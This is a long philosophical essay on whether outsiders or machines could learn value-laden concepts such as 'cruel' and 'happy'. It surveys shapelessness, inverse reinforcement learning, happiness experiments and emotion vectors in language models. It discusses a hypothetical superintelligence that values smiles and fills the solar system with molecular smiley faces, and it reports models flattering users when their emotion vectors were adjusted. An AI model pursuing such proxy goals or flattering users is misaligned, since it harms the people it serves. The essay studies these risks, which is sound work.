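McDowell makes his argument in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). Non-cognitivism is the view that value judgements express attitudes and do not state facts. According to Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, non-cognitivists claim that a thick concept separates into a descriptive part and an evaluative part, and that a person could master the descriptive part without evaluating anything. On this view, someone who calls an act cruel detects some ordinary feature of the act and disapproves of it.

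If that is right, McDowell reasoned, some non-evaluative classification must cover exactly the cruel acts. An outsider who neither felt disapproval nor saw any point in it could learn this classification from examples and then apply "cruel" to new cases as well as anyone. McDowell doubted that an outsider could always do this. He suggested that there may be no such classification to learn, because cruel acts may have nothing in common that anyone could state in non-evaluative terms. This claim is now known as shapelessness, a label from Simon Blackburn.

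Examples make it plausible that no simple descriptive test picks out cruel acts. *Shapelessness in Context* (Väyrynen 2014) quotes Margaret Little's observation that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while the pain of a spinal tap is not. The amount of pain doesn't separate the three acts from the spinal tap, which can hurt a good deal, and neither does intention, since nobody forgets on purpose. Further facts can also change whether an act is cruel or kind. In an example of Simon Kirchin's, it may be cruel to refuse chocolate to a child who badly wants it, but kind if the chocolate might rot her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, it may be kinder to share the chocolate anyway.

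Value depends on ordinary facts, so if one act is cruel and another is not, they must also differ in some factual way. Philosophers call this principle supervenience. McDowell accepted it but pointed out that it does not guarantee a factual classification of cruel acts, because the difference need not be the same for every pair of acts. Someone could describe every cruel act in history in complete physical detail and still have only a very long list, which would not show them how to classify a new act.

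How much the outsider's failure would prove depends on what the non-cognitivist says "tactful" or "cruel" means. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, begins with the simplest analysis:

x is tactful if and only if x has T, and x is good because it has T

R. M. Hare held that anyone who judges one thing good because it fits some non-evaluative description T must judge everything else that fits T good as well. T alone would then pick out exactly the tactful acts, and an outsider could identify them by T and ignore whether they are good. If outsiders cannot do this, Hare's analysis is wrong.

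But other analyses remain possible. According to one, the meaning of "tactful" specifies only a general type of property, such as being related to concern for other people's feelings, and evaluation determines which properties of that type make an act good. Tactful acts would still have a precise non-evaluative description. An outsider could in principle discover it, but she would be very unlikely to do so without following the insiders' evaluations. So even if outsiders find thick concepts hard, cruelty may still have a non-evaluative pattern that is difficult to detect. Roberts notes that McDowell gave no proof of shapelessness and claimed only to be removing a prejudice against it. She thinks neither side has a decisive argument.

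There is a further reason for caution in using McDowell's argument to judge whether other minds could learn "cruel". The argument relies on the premise that an outsider would fail to learn it, which is the point in question.

### Williams's observer

Bernard Williams developed a related idea in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Roberts reports that Williams first heard it from Iris Murdoch and Philippa Foot in a seminar in the 1950s. Williams agreed that nobody can predict how a community will extend a thick concept without seeing what interest the concept serves. But he described an observer, such as an ethnographer, who sees this without sharing the community's values. She can predict which acts its members will apply the word to, and even join their discussions of doubtful cases, although she would never use the word on her own behalf. Many atheists can do this with "blasphemous",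 and a historian of duelling can say which insults a gentleman had to answer without believing that anyone should have fought.

McDowell's outsider looks only at the acts, while Williams's ethnographer also imagines why the people judging them care, and predicts their judgements from that. Williams's example shows that someone can learn a thick concept without adopting the values behind it. It gives less reason to think that a very different mind could do so, because the ethnographer has the same emotions as the people she studies and can use her own reactions as a guide. A mind that had never felt shame or resentment would need another way to work out why those people care.

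### Whether there must be a pattern to learn

The main reply to shapelessness comes from Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They argue that everyone who uses a moral word learned it from a finite number of examples, then applied it to new cases. If the examples had nothing in common apart from the word, a learner would have nothing to carry over to the next case. So the examples must share a pattern that a finite mind can learn.

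Jackson, Pettit and Smith also stress how much moral judgement depends on descriptive information. Suppose someone hears that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and decides that it was right. Later she learns that many more people died as a result, and returns to her first verdict. She received only descriptive information at each step. The pattern connecting descriptions to judgements can be complicated, and they are prepared to accept that a consideration that counts in favour of one act may count against another. A learner doesn't have to be able to state the pattern, just as most people follow the grammar of their language without being able to write down its rules.

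Defenders of shapelessness can answer that the pattern is evaluative. Roberts says that what tactful acts have in common is that they are tactful. On this account, a child learns "cruel" by learning to see cruelty, much as she learns "funny" by coming to find things funny. This fits how parents teach "cruel", since they rarely define it and often ask how the other child must feel. But it doesn't explain how the child's brain gets from the light and sound she receives to the judgment that an act is cruel. Whatever process does this must be finite, because her brain is finite.

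This suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. There may be no short description of cruel acts that doesn't refer to human beings, but humans sort acts in a consistent pattern, as they do colours. An outsider who modelled how humans sort acts could apply "cruel" roughly as they do, even if the acts themselves were shapeless. McDowell's distinction between eliciting a response and meriting it still matters, since a model of human verdicts would reproduce human mistakes, but human learners also start from the verdicts of fallible teachers.

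Shapelessness is also hard to reconcile with how people learn words like "tactful". As Roberts points out, it allows that two acts could share all their own non-evaluative features while only one was tactful, because of something in their surroundings. To guarantee the same verdict, one might have to compare everything in the two worlds where the acts took place. Children learn "tactful" without checking the whole world, so people must rely on a much smaller set of facts when they apply the word, and another learner could look for those facts.

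Väyrynen questions whether shapelessness has anything special to do with value. He separates two claims that writers on the subject often conflate. The weaker claim is that the *meaning* of "cruel" includes no non-evaluative pattern. This could be true even if people could discover such a pattern by investigation, as chemists discovered what samples of water have in common. The stronger claim is that no such pattern unites the word's *extension*, whether or not it belongs to the meaning. Little's examples support the weaker claim well but are poor evidence for the stronger one.

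He points out that many words that do not evaluate are just as hard to define in other terms. Nobody can say what all painful experiences have in common without using "painful" or a near-synonym. Biologists classify parts of organisms by their form. The same part may develop normally without a certain gene but fail to develop after the loss of a few cells, so a list of underlying molecules does not define it. Philosophers have notoriously struggled to define even "horse". On his view, the examples show at most that nobody can specify what "cruel" covers without using the concept of cruelty, which would be true whether or not the concept was evaluative. In *Thick Concepts*, he suggests that most words like "cruel" do not evaluate by virtue of their meaning, and that speakers merely tend to use them in ways that convey an evaluation.

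Some thick concepts may even have a simple non-evaluative pattern once the context is clear. Väyrynen's example is "selfish". Suppose that an act is selfish if someone takes a benefit for herself at the cost of a benefit to others that is larger by at least k:

benefit to others − benefit to self ≥ k

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that k is 10 among strangers and 2 within a family. Taking 5 units of benefit for oneself when others could have had 12 is then selfish within a family, because the difference of 7 exceeds the limit, but not among strangers. Each setting has its own cut-off, so a person who looks at all selfish acts together will find no single one. Väyrynen argues that the same may hold for terms that depend on several qualities, such as "a good philosopher", once the context fixes how much clarity, originality and rigour each count.

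This correction is useful because much of the apparent disorder in thick concepts may come from mixing contexts. But the outsider's task still involves human values. People expect more generosity towards a sister than towards a stranger because of what they think relatives owe each other, so she has to learn something about those expectations to predict k. She also has to measure benefits, which may require a view of what is good for people.

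The argument therefore supports only a modest version of shapelessness, which is that an outsider should not expect to find a short definition of "cruel" that doesn't refer to cruelty or to the people who judge it. The stronger claim, that no non-evaluative pattern of any length exists, remains unproven. Väyrynen reports that the strongest version he has seen anyone explicitly defend is that shapelessness is true for all we know, and he replies that, for all we know, it could equally be false.

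### How long a description the boundary needs

Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion without relying on shapelessness. He allows that a mind could describe the boundaries of value-laden concepts in factual terms, but argues that the description would be very long. For example, a machine that knew all of human biology could have concepts for thyroid hormones and serotonin. These would be the right concepts for predicting what happens in a body, but they do not indicate which changes people would mind. "Harm" seems simple to humans because they already have the machinery for judging it, so they are likely to underestimate how much they would have to explain to a mind without that machinery.

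A rough calculation shows why a few examples would not be enough. Suppose that the shortest description of the boundary of "cruel", in the machine's own vocabulary, takes 1,000 bits, or yes-or-no choices. The machine then has to pick one boundary out of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ that take equally long to describe. If all of them start out equally likely, no single example, labelled "cruel" or "not cruel", is guaranteed to eliminate more than half of the remaining candidates. After 20 examples, 2⁹⁸⁰ may still be left. A machine that favours short descriptions, as most good learners do, will by then have settled on a simpler boundary that happens to fit all 20.

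Yudkowsky argues that "poison", which looks like a purely factual concept, means something like a substance that has bad results for the person who takes it. People who agree about everything vodka does to the liver may still disagree about whether it is a poison. Chemotherapy drugs kill healthy cells as well as cancerous ones, but a doctor who prescribes them is not usually poisoning the patient. A machine could learn every effect of every substance from biology alone. To learn which substances people call poisons, it must also know which effects people want to avoid and which of those they will accept in return for a benefit.

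His other example is "person". Suppose programmers train a machine to recognise persons so that it will avoid harming them, but none of their examples includes a cryonically stored brain, one preserved at very low temperature after legal death in the hope that later technology will revive the person. By most simple measures a frozen brain is more like a rock than a living human, so the machine will probably not classify it as a person. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who wants to avoid harm should presume that it is a person until there is proof that it isn't. That presumption rests on the possibility of revival, which played no part in any of the training examples.

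The example is less clear than he supposes, since many people would regard the frozen brain as human remains. But his general point doesn't depend on people agreeing about the verdict. People on both sides would consider things that had been irrelevant in ordinary cases, such as whether revival is possible and what the brain's owner wanted. A learner that had fitted a boundary to ordinary cases could not tell from that boundary that these things matter.

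Yudkowsky's earlier essay "Magical Categories" (2008) retells a story about a neural network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks. The network passed its tests, but it had learned to recognise the weather, because the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny ones. Although the story may well be a legend, it illustrates the problem, since sorting by tanks and sorting by weather gave the same result for every picture the network had seen.

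### Learning the boundary from data about humans

A concept with a long description is hard to learn only if the learner has few examples. Botanists learn tree species, for instance, which also take a long time to describe. In the calculation above, 1,000 well-chosen examples could in principle be enough, and humans have left far more than that. Novels, court judgements, letters and gossip are full of people calling acts cruel or brave, often with reasons and often with an objection from someone else.

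Reasons help a machine with new cases in a way that labels alone do not. A machine that had read about comas, brain death and people missing at sea would know that humans treat someone differently when there is a chance of getting them back. It could predict that the chance of revival would also matter for a frozen brain. It might not predict what humans would decide, but it would no longer group the brain with rocks just because both are cold and still.

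De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives a more systematic reason for optimism. He notes that people care about far more than their behaviour reveals. He would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had occasion to run away from one. He is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron's, whom he has never met, would feel the same, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values, such as health. Many values depend on others in this way, so an observer who knows some of them can work out more.

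De Font-Reaulx writes the value V of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is the value that o has in itself and each Impact is the difference that o makes to the expected value of some further outcome xᵢ. Suppose that Miriam sees no value in a flu vaccination for its own sake, and that having the flu is worth −100 to her and not having it 0. If she believes that the vaccine lowers her risk from 10% to 4%, the expected loss falls from 10 to 4, so being vaccinated is worth 6 to her. If she believes she is immune anyway, it is worth nothing. An observer can also reason in the other direction. When Miriam goes for a flu shot, he can infer that she wants to be vaccinated, and from this that she wants to avoid the flu.

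The same reasoning explains one of Little's cases. The patient accepts the pain of a spinal tap because she wants a diagnosis, and the doctor causes it for the same purpose, so an observer who knew what both of them wanted would not expect people to call the procedure cruel. The forgotten invitation is harder to explain. To see why it hurts, the observer has to know that people value being remembered by their friends, probably for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx's method can add to a set of basic values, but it needs that set to start with. His paper also reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how well the method would work with real people, whose values are often inconsistent.

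An observer who infers a person's values from her behaviour may also misjudge how she sees her situation. Inverse reinforcement learning, a standard technique for this, assumes that the person knows how her surroundings work and acts more or less optimally, then looks for the goals that best explain what she does. In an example from *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), Alice prefers the coffee at a bakery, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't realise that the building is unlocked, so she goes to a fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

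The researchers turned this into a set of mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and blue blocks. Some blocks had a lighter notch that a person could walk through. They simulated four people, one for each combination of a preferred colour and either noticing the notches or taking every block to be solid, and ran each through three mazes. One program then inferred only the person's preference from her route. A second program inferred her preference and her understanding of the maze together, using

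P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

where ζ is the route, R is what the person values and T̃ is how she thinks the maze works.

The two programs did equally well when the person understood notches. The hard case was a person who preferred pink but did not notice the notches, because she could reach the pink goal in only one of the three mazes. The first program was confident that she preferred yellow, which was wrong, while the second got her preference right. When 100 human participants judged the same routes, 70% were right about this person, and 98% or 99% were right about each of the others. Their judgements correlated more closely with the second program's (0.97) than with the first's (0.76), although with only four cases these correlations mean little by themselves.

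Rane and colleagues also derived a limit on how much worse an observer could do by ignoring the person's own view of the maze. The limit is proportional to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much weight the person gives to the future. When γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, this factor rises from 90 to 9,900. Mistakes about how people see their situation could therefore matter most when the observer tries to explain long-term plans.

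The experiment was small even by the standards of 2023, and its "concepts" were features of a maze. The second program's designers had told it about both ways of seeing the blocks, so it only had to choose between them, whereas an outsider trying to learn "cruel" might have no candidate close to the human concept. The study does show that an observer who ignores how a person sees her situation can be wrong about what she wants. The human participants mostly avoided this mistake, but the instructions had warned them that some people might overlook the notches, and the researchers asked them directly whether each person had realised that she could walk through.

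### Sharing human values and modelling them

The evidence supports the view that an outsider must model human values to apply a concept such as cruelty. This is weaker than the conclusion often drawn from McDowell's argument, that she must share those values. She needs to represent what people want, what they resent and what they think they owe each other, and to use this when she meets a new case. A mind with no contact with humans is therefore unlikely to arrive at exactly our concept of cruelty. But the outsider does not have to object to cruelty herself. A skilled bully may know better than most people what will be cruel to a particular victim, and he uses that knowledge to choose what to say.

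Modelling is least adequate where humans disagree. Members of a family may argue for years about whether it was cruel to tell a dying man the truth. A perfect model of the family would predict what each member says, and might predict who would eventually change her mind. If the outsider wanted to know whether it really *was* cruel, she could extend the model to what they would think after more reflection, but they might still disagree. To go further, she would have to take a side, which would require values of her own.

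## Happiness: a state of mind or a judgement about a life

Happiness looks easier for an outsider to learn than cruelty. She has to work out what people resent and what they think they owe each other to tell whether an act was cruel, but she may only need to know how someone feels to tell whether that person is happy. Most psychologists who study happiness define it this way. They count a person as happy if she often has pleasant feelings, rarely has unpleasant ones, and is satisfied with her life when she thinks about it. Being satisfied involves a value judgement, but the person makes it herself and the psychologist only has to record it.

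The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this psychological sense of "happiness" from another, in which it means a life that goes well for the person living it. Philosophers have long argued about whether a state of mind is enough for happiness. Phillips, Nyholm and Liao recount some cases from this debate in *The Good in Happiness*. Philippa Foot thought that a Nazi who had run a death camp and escaped to Brazil could not be truly happy there. Richard Kraut imagined a man who wants his friends' love and admiration above all else. His friends only pretend to feel this way, but he believes them and is delighted. Kraut denied that this man was happy.

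Others think that ordinary speakers use "happy" only for a state of mind. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert wrote that it makes sense to call a man happy after a day spent killing his parents. If he is right, an outsider could learn the concept by studying human feelings, whereas on Foot's view the outsider would also need to know which lives are good.

For a long time there was little evidence about what ordinary speakers mean by "happy". Dan Haybron reported some informal surveys in *The Folk Concept(s) of Happiness* and concluded that "happy" is mainly a psychological term, while "happy life" is closer to well-being. A reply, *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisited*, describes one of Haybron's cases, a man who believes everything in his life is going well when it is going terribly. People said he lacked well-being but was happy.

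### Equal feelings, different lives

The first experiments to challenge this view kept a person's feelings the same and varied the kind of life she led. In *The Ordinary Concept of Happiness (and Others Like It)*, Phillips, Misenheimer and Knobe had participants read about Maria, a woman who enjoys her days and would not want to be doing anything else. In one version she is caring, with a loving family and good friends. In the other she has no real friends and cares only about parties and status. Participants rated how much they agreed that Maria is happy, on a scale from 1 to 7, and gave the caring Maria much higher ratings. A later paper from the same group reports a Cohen's d of 1.6 for the difference. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings, and researchers usually call 0.8 large.

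Other participants read that Maria feels terrible all the time and thinks her life is a failure, and rated whether she is *unhappy*. This time, which life she led made no significant difference to their ratings. An outsider could therefore learn "unhappy" from feelings alone and still misapply "happy". The researchers found a similar contrast between love and lust. People were readier to say that a woman loved her boyfriend if he was kind than if he was cruel, but his kindness made no significant difference to whether they said she felt lust.

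The two Marias differ in friendships and family as well as in morality, so the study doesn't show which of these matters. Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues varied morality more directly in *True Happiness* (2017). In one of their stories, a nurse, Sarah, feels good nearly every day and is highly satisfied with her life. Depending on the version, she feels this way because she gives sick children vitamins or because she poisons them. Other stories involve a janitor and an uncle.

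The researchers recruited 593 people for the first study, about half of them academics, including specialists in happiness. They excluded anyone who did not accept that the person in the story felt good, rarely felt bad and was satisfied. Of the remaining participants, 269 each read one version of a story, and their average happiness ratings were 6.34 out of 7 for good characters and 5.44 for bad ones (d = 0.66). Another 184 read both versions and gave average ratings of 6.48 and 5.63 (d = 0.55). The specialists showed the same pattern as everyone else, even though their field's definition of happiness leaves morality out.

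Phillips and colleagues considered three explanations. People might have a purely psychological concept of happiness but apply it in a biased way, for example because they don't like to credit bad people with anything good. They might assume that bad people feel worse than described in the story. Or morality might be part of the concept itself.

The second study tested for bias by trying to make happiness seem less desirable. Before reading about a good or bad person, participants watched a short lecture on research linking happiness either to creativity and health or to selfishness and discrimination. The negative lecture lowered their average agreement that happiness is a good thing from 6.69 to 5.23. If people withheld the word "happy" from the bad person because it was a compliment, this lecture should have made them withhold it less. But among the 117 participants analysed, morality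 had the same effect after either lecture. Happiness ratings averaged 6.27 for the good person and 3.88 for the bad person (d = 1.6). The gap may be larger than in the first study partly because the researchers did not exclude people who doubted the description of the person's feelings.

The third study compared a violent white supremacist with a shallow liar who uses others to get ahead. If dislike lowers ratings of happiness, the white supremacist should seem less happy, but the 201 participants rated the white supremacist happier, at 5.74 against 5.23. This counts against a simple bias from dislike, but it also fits poorly with the view that people are happy in proportion to how good they are. Phillips and colleagues suggest that the relevant value might be closer to having a meaningful life, which participants may have thought the extremist had in some sense.

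The researchers tested whether people assume that bad characters feel worse by asking 203 participants to rate either "is happy" or "feels good". Participants rated good characters as happier than bad ones (6.59 versus 5.87), but the ratings for "feels good" were almost identical (6.60 and 6.57). A version with 403 participants replaced "feels good" with a row of seven photographs of a face, ranging from miserable to delighted. Morality again had a significant effect on happiness but not on the choice of face.

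In the last study, 400 people read about lives that differed either in morality or in things like wealth and work. The researchers told half of them how the characters felt. The average happiness ratings were:

| What differed between the lives | Feelings described? | Good life | Bad life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | No | 4.65 | 2.20 |
| Morality | Yes | 6.29 | 4.93 |
| Wealth, work or surroundings | No | 5.76 | 2.57 |
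| Wealth, work or surroundings | Yes | 6.49 | 6.20 |

Once people knew how the woman felt, her poverty made no significant difference to their ratings of her happiness, so they evidently treat poverty as a sign that someone is unlikely to feel good. Immorality still lowered the ratings by more than a point. Phillips and colleagues take this to show that morality is one of the criteria for happiness and not just evidence about feelings.

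### How many people use "happy" this way

In a draft paper, *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, Kneer and Haybron (2023) re-examined the ratings of participants who had read both versions of a story in the first study of *True Happiness*. They found that 67% had rated the good and bad characters exactly equally happy. The average gap of 0.85 points therefore came entirely from the remaining third, who must have rated the characters roughly two and a half points apart on average.

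The results for individual stories are hard to explain by morality. About 80% of participants judged the nurse who poisons children as happy as the nurse who helps them. Only about 60% gave equal ratings to the two janitors, although the bad one merely steals from students' lockers. Participants' comments suggest that this is because he steals to buy alcohol, which several people took as a sign of addiction and so of unhappiness. Similarly, some people wrote that the uncle who molests his niece must be sick, deluded or fighting inner demons. Kneer and Haybron conclude that these participants were making inferences about his mind despite the story's instructions not to.

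Kneer and Haybron then wrote stories about wrongdoers who could plausibly feel comfortable with what they did. One describes a slave owner in the American South in the early 1800s who treats his slaves as others in the region do, gives them little thought, enjoys his family and hobbies, and sleeps well. The story contrasts him with a doctor who has the same comforts. The other contrasts a warrior who tortures captives with a merciful trader from the same tribe. The 164 participants judged the bad characters far less moral than the good ones (d = 1.85) but only slightly less happy (d = 0.35), and about four in five rated them equally happy. When Kneer and Haybron asked directly whether "happy" should also imply being a good person, about four in five said no.

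Participants probably didn't excuse the slave owner by the standards of his time, since they thought badly of his character. A defender of the moral reading might reply that the slave owner's pleasure comes from his family and hobbies, whereas Sarah's comes from poisoning children. *The Good in Happiness* proposes that being happy means having good feelings when one ought to have them, and Sarah ought not to enjoy what she does. Rodrigo Díaz and Kevin Reuter (2021), in *Feeling the Right Way*, similarly found that people are more willing to attribute an emotion when it fits the situation. But most participants thought Sarah was just as happy as the good nurse, so this reply doesn't show that the moral reading is the usual one.

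Hidden distress doesn't explain everything either. In *True Happiness*, participants thought that good and bad characters felt equally good, yet judged the bad ones less happy. Perhaps someone can feel good and still be troubled underneath, and the researchers' questions missed the difference. It is also possible that a minority uses "happy" in a moral sense, which would fit both sets of experiments.

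Other phrases do involve a judgement about the whole life. In *The Folk Concept of the Good Life*, Kneer and Haybron gave 283 people the same kind of story and asked whether each character was happy, was doing well and led a good life. A character's immorality had fairly small effects on judgements of happiness (d = 0.36) and doing well (d = 0.43), but a large effect on judgements of a good life (d = 1.02). Their paper *Happiness and well-being* (2024) reports that for about two thirds of participants, a person's external circumstances made no difference to whether they judged her happy. Circumstances made more difference to judgements of whether she was doing well or had a good life.

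For most English speakers, "happy" seems to be a psychological concept, so an outsider could learn it without deciding how people should live. To learn "a good life", she would have to model human values, much as she would for "cruel". With careful observation, she could also learn that some speakers use "happy" in a more demanding way, and predict which ones, just as she could learn that a word has two meanings.

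### Happiness in other languages

All of this concerns modern English, which may be unusual. *Concepts of Happiness Across Time and Cultures* (Oishi et al., 2013) examined dictionary definitions from 30 countries and found that in 24 of them the word for happiness also meant good luck or favourable circumstances. The English word once had this sense too, as "happy coincidence" and "perhaps" still show, but American dictionaries came to treat it as archaic and to define happiness by feelings. Dictionaries may preserve meanings that speakers have stopped using, so the count probably overstates how often people think of luck today. Even so, a visitor who learned the concept from older texts would judge a person's happiness by her fortunes, while one who learned it from Americans now would judge it by her moods.

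The moral element may be more widespread. In *Happiness Is from the Soul* (2021), Fan Yang, Joshua Knobe and Yarrow Dunham found that children as young as four judged bad people less happy than good people, even when both felt good. Whether a person was clever made no such difference, so the children were not just attributing every good quality to people they liked. Chinese adults showed the moral effect with two different words for "happy", *gaoxing* and *kuaile*, although *gaoxing* is more purely descriptive. The researchers took this to suggest that the link between happiness and morality does not depend on a particular language. Kneer and Haybron's worry applies here too, since children and adults in any country may expect bad people to have troubles that a story leaves out.

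Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues (2019) compared far more languages in *Emotion Semantics Show Both Cultural Variation and Universal Structure*, using word lists from 2,474 languages to study 24 emotion concepts. A language colexifies two concepts if it has one word for both, as English does with "funny" for amusing and strange. People probably find concepts similar if many languages colexify them. The researchers built a network of colexified concepts for each of 20 language families and compared the networks.

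The emotion networks varied widely between language families, more than similar networks for colour words did. Anxiety, for example, was close to fear in the Tai-Kadai languages of South-East Asia and southern China, but closer to grief and regret in the Austroasiatic family. Neighbouring families had more similar networks, which suggests that people partly inherit or borrow their ways of grouping emotions. But two properties predicted the groupings across families: valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and how much it arouses the body. Languages rarely use one word for both a pleasant and an unpleasant emotion.

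Humans everywhere seem to distinguish good feelings from bad ones, though the finer categories vary. But all humans have similar bodies and nervous systems, so distantly related animals are a better test of whether different minds converge on this distinction.

### Good and bad moods in other animals

Researchers can test whether a rat behaves like a person in a bad mood, even though it can't tell them how it feels. Anxious and depressed people tend to interpret ambiguous events pessimistically. In 2004, Emma Harding, Elizabeth Paul and Michael Mendl looked for the same tendency in rats. They trained the animals to press a lever for food when they heard one tone, and to avoid pressing it when they heard another, since pressing then set off an unpleasant burst of noise. They then kept some of the rats in unpredictable conditions, with changes such as damp bedding or an unfamiliar cage mate,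 and played all the rats tones between the two familiar ones. When the tone was close to the one that meant food, the rats from unpredictable conditions pressed the lever more slowly and less often than the others.

This is called a judgement-bias test, and researchers have adapted it for many species. Melissa Bateson and Stephanie Matheson (2007) taught starlings that dishes with lids of one shade of grey contained tasty worms and those with lids of another contained bitter ones. Birds that had recently lost the perches and other enrichments in their cages were less willing to try lids of an intermediate shade. In 2011, Bateson and other colleagues taught honeybees that one mixture of smells came with sugar and another with bitter quinine, then shook some of the bees for a minute, roughly as a predator attacking the hive might. The shaken bees were more likely than the others to keep their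 mouthparts in when they smelled an intermediate mixture closer to the quinine one.

Moods can improve too. Clint Perry, Luigi Baciadonna and Lars Chittka (2016) found that bumblebees flew faster towards a target of an ambiguous colour after an unexpected drop of sugar solution. A drug that blocks the chemical messenger dopamine removed the effect. Malgorzata Lagisz and colleagues (2020) combined 71 judgement-bias studies on 22 species and found that animals in better conditions responded more optimistically. The effect was small on average, but larger when they left out the familiar, unambiguous signals.

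A simple model of the rats' choice shows why these results are hard to interpret. Suppose a rat gives probability p to an ambiguous tone meaning food. Food is worth g to it, and the noise costs it c. Pressing the lever is worthwhile if

p · g > (1 − p) · c

If g is 3 and c is 2, the rat should press when p is above 0.4. A rat in bad conditions could press less often because it expects food less (a lower p), has less appetite (a lower g) or is more bothered by noise (a higher c). Only the first is pessimism in the usual sense. Any of the three could accompany a bad mood in humans, but each could also occur without a general state that affects all of them.

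Researchers therefore look for the same shift across several kinds of behaviour. In the bumblebee study, bees given sugar also resumed feeding sooner after a simulated spider attack. If one event changes how an animal responds to food, danger and uncertainty, it is more reasonable to attribute a single good or bad state to the animal. Such a state would be useful to almost any creature, because recent successes and failures are evidence about what will happen next. For example, a bee that has just been shaken has reason to be cautious about strange smells. None of this shows that the bee feels anything, and a simple program that kept a running average of its rewards could pass the same test.

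The tests also don't measure life satisfaction, the third part of the psychologists' definition of happiness. To be satisfied with her life, a person has to think about it as a whole and compare it with some standard. Nobody has shown that a starling or a bee does this. At most, these animals share the other two parts of happiness, feeling good and not feeling bad.

Having a mood also does not require a concept of moods. A bee can be in a bad state without sorting other bees by whether they are in good or bad states. Jessie Adriaense and colleagues (2019) reported something closer to such sorting in ravens. Birds that watched another raven react to disappointing food became more pessimistic, although they could not see the food. The watchers must have detected something in the other bird's behaviour, but they may have caught its mood as people catch yawns, without representing it as a mood.

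A visitor without moods would also have reason to form a concept of happiness as a state of mind, but only after meeting creatures that had moods. If she studied animals on Earth, she would find that a single variable, ranging from bad to good, helped her predict what a rat, a starling or a person would do next. She would form the concept of life satisfaction later, if at all, after studying humans in particular.

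### Learning happiness from smiles

In *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building fairly simple machines that would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into a much more intelligent machine as its basic values, so that human happiness would reward it and human unhappiness would punish it.

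Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might learn to value smiles instead of happiness. If every example of happiness it saw was a picture of a smiling face, it might also count a tiny smiley face made of a few molecules as happiness. A powerful enough machine could then fill the solar system with these faces and be rewarded for each one, even though nobody would be left to be happy.

Hibbard replied that this assumed an absurdly bad version of his idea. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligent machine, they could also build a system that recognised human expressions better than people do, and that it would certainly not mistake a microscopic drawing for a human face. He had also proposed using voices and body language, which a drawing doesn't have.

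Yudkowsky quoted this reply in "Magical Categories" and accepted that a superintelligent machine could tell a molecular smiley from a person. But which of the two it would *value* depends on where its training put the boundary, and it could not have learned to exclude molecular smileys from examples that included none, as with the frozen brain. Engineers could add molecular smileys as negative examples, but they would have to think of every other substitute too. The machine might notice that its designers had meant happiness and still have no reason to prefer it to smiles.

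As an argument about learning concepts, this is strongest against a learner that sees only one kind of sign. People smile at customers they dislike and cry at weddings. A learner that also heard what they said to friends afterwards, and saw what they chose the next day, would find no single sign reliable, and the best explanation of all the signs together would be a state of the person. More evidence of this kind would help a machine form the concept of happiness, but would not by itself make happiness one of the machine's goals. Yudkowsky's main concern was what goals the machine would have, so Hibbard's answer about accuracy did not fully address it.

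Hibbard later changed his approach. In papers from 2012, he proposed that a machine should build a model of the world, including the people in it, and take its goals from how those people would rate possible outcomes, rather than from a smile detector. This still leaves open what the ratings should measure, since people might rate an outcome by how it would feel or by whether it would make for a good life.

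### Emotion concepts in language models

Language models learn from much richer evidence than faces. They train by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of mostly human writing, where people describe their feelings, what caused them and how they acted as a result. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, where the researchers work. They reasoned that a model predicting what a frustrated customer will write next would do better if it represented frustration.

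They chose 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each without naming the emotion. They then recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, and calculated a direction for each emotion e:

vₑ = (average activation for stories about e) − (average activation for all emotions)

After removing patterns that also appeared in neutral dialogues, the researchers tested whether these directions, or emotion vectors, responded to other text. The "happy" vector was more active when a user wrote that his daughter had just taken her first steps. In another test, users reported taking a painkiller, and only the number of milligrams varied. The emotion vectors responded differently to safe and dangerous doses.

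The vectors also affected what the model chose. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating system used in chess. When they strengthened the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity, that activity's score rose by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time. Strengthening the "hostile" vector lowered scores by an average of 303 points. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that these effects do not show that the model feels anything.

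Claude's emotion vectors are arranged much as psychologists arrange human emotions, differing mainly in valence and secondarily in arousal. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), Hollowell repeated this part of the study on a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that had not been trained as an assistant, using 205,200 new stories by Claude. Valence in Gemma correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. Arousal correlated at 0.67, but only in the later stages of the model's processing and with all 171 emotions included, so he did not count it as replicated. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes related work in which adjusting valence and arousal alone changed how often models refused requests or flattered users.

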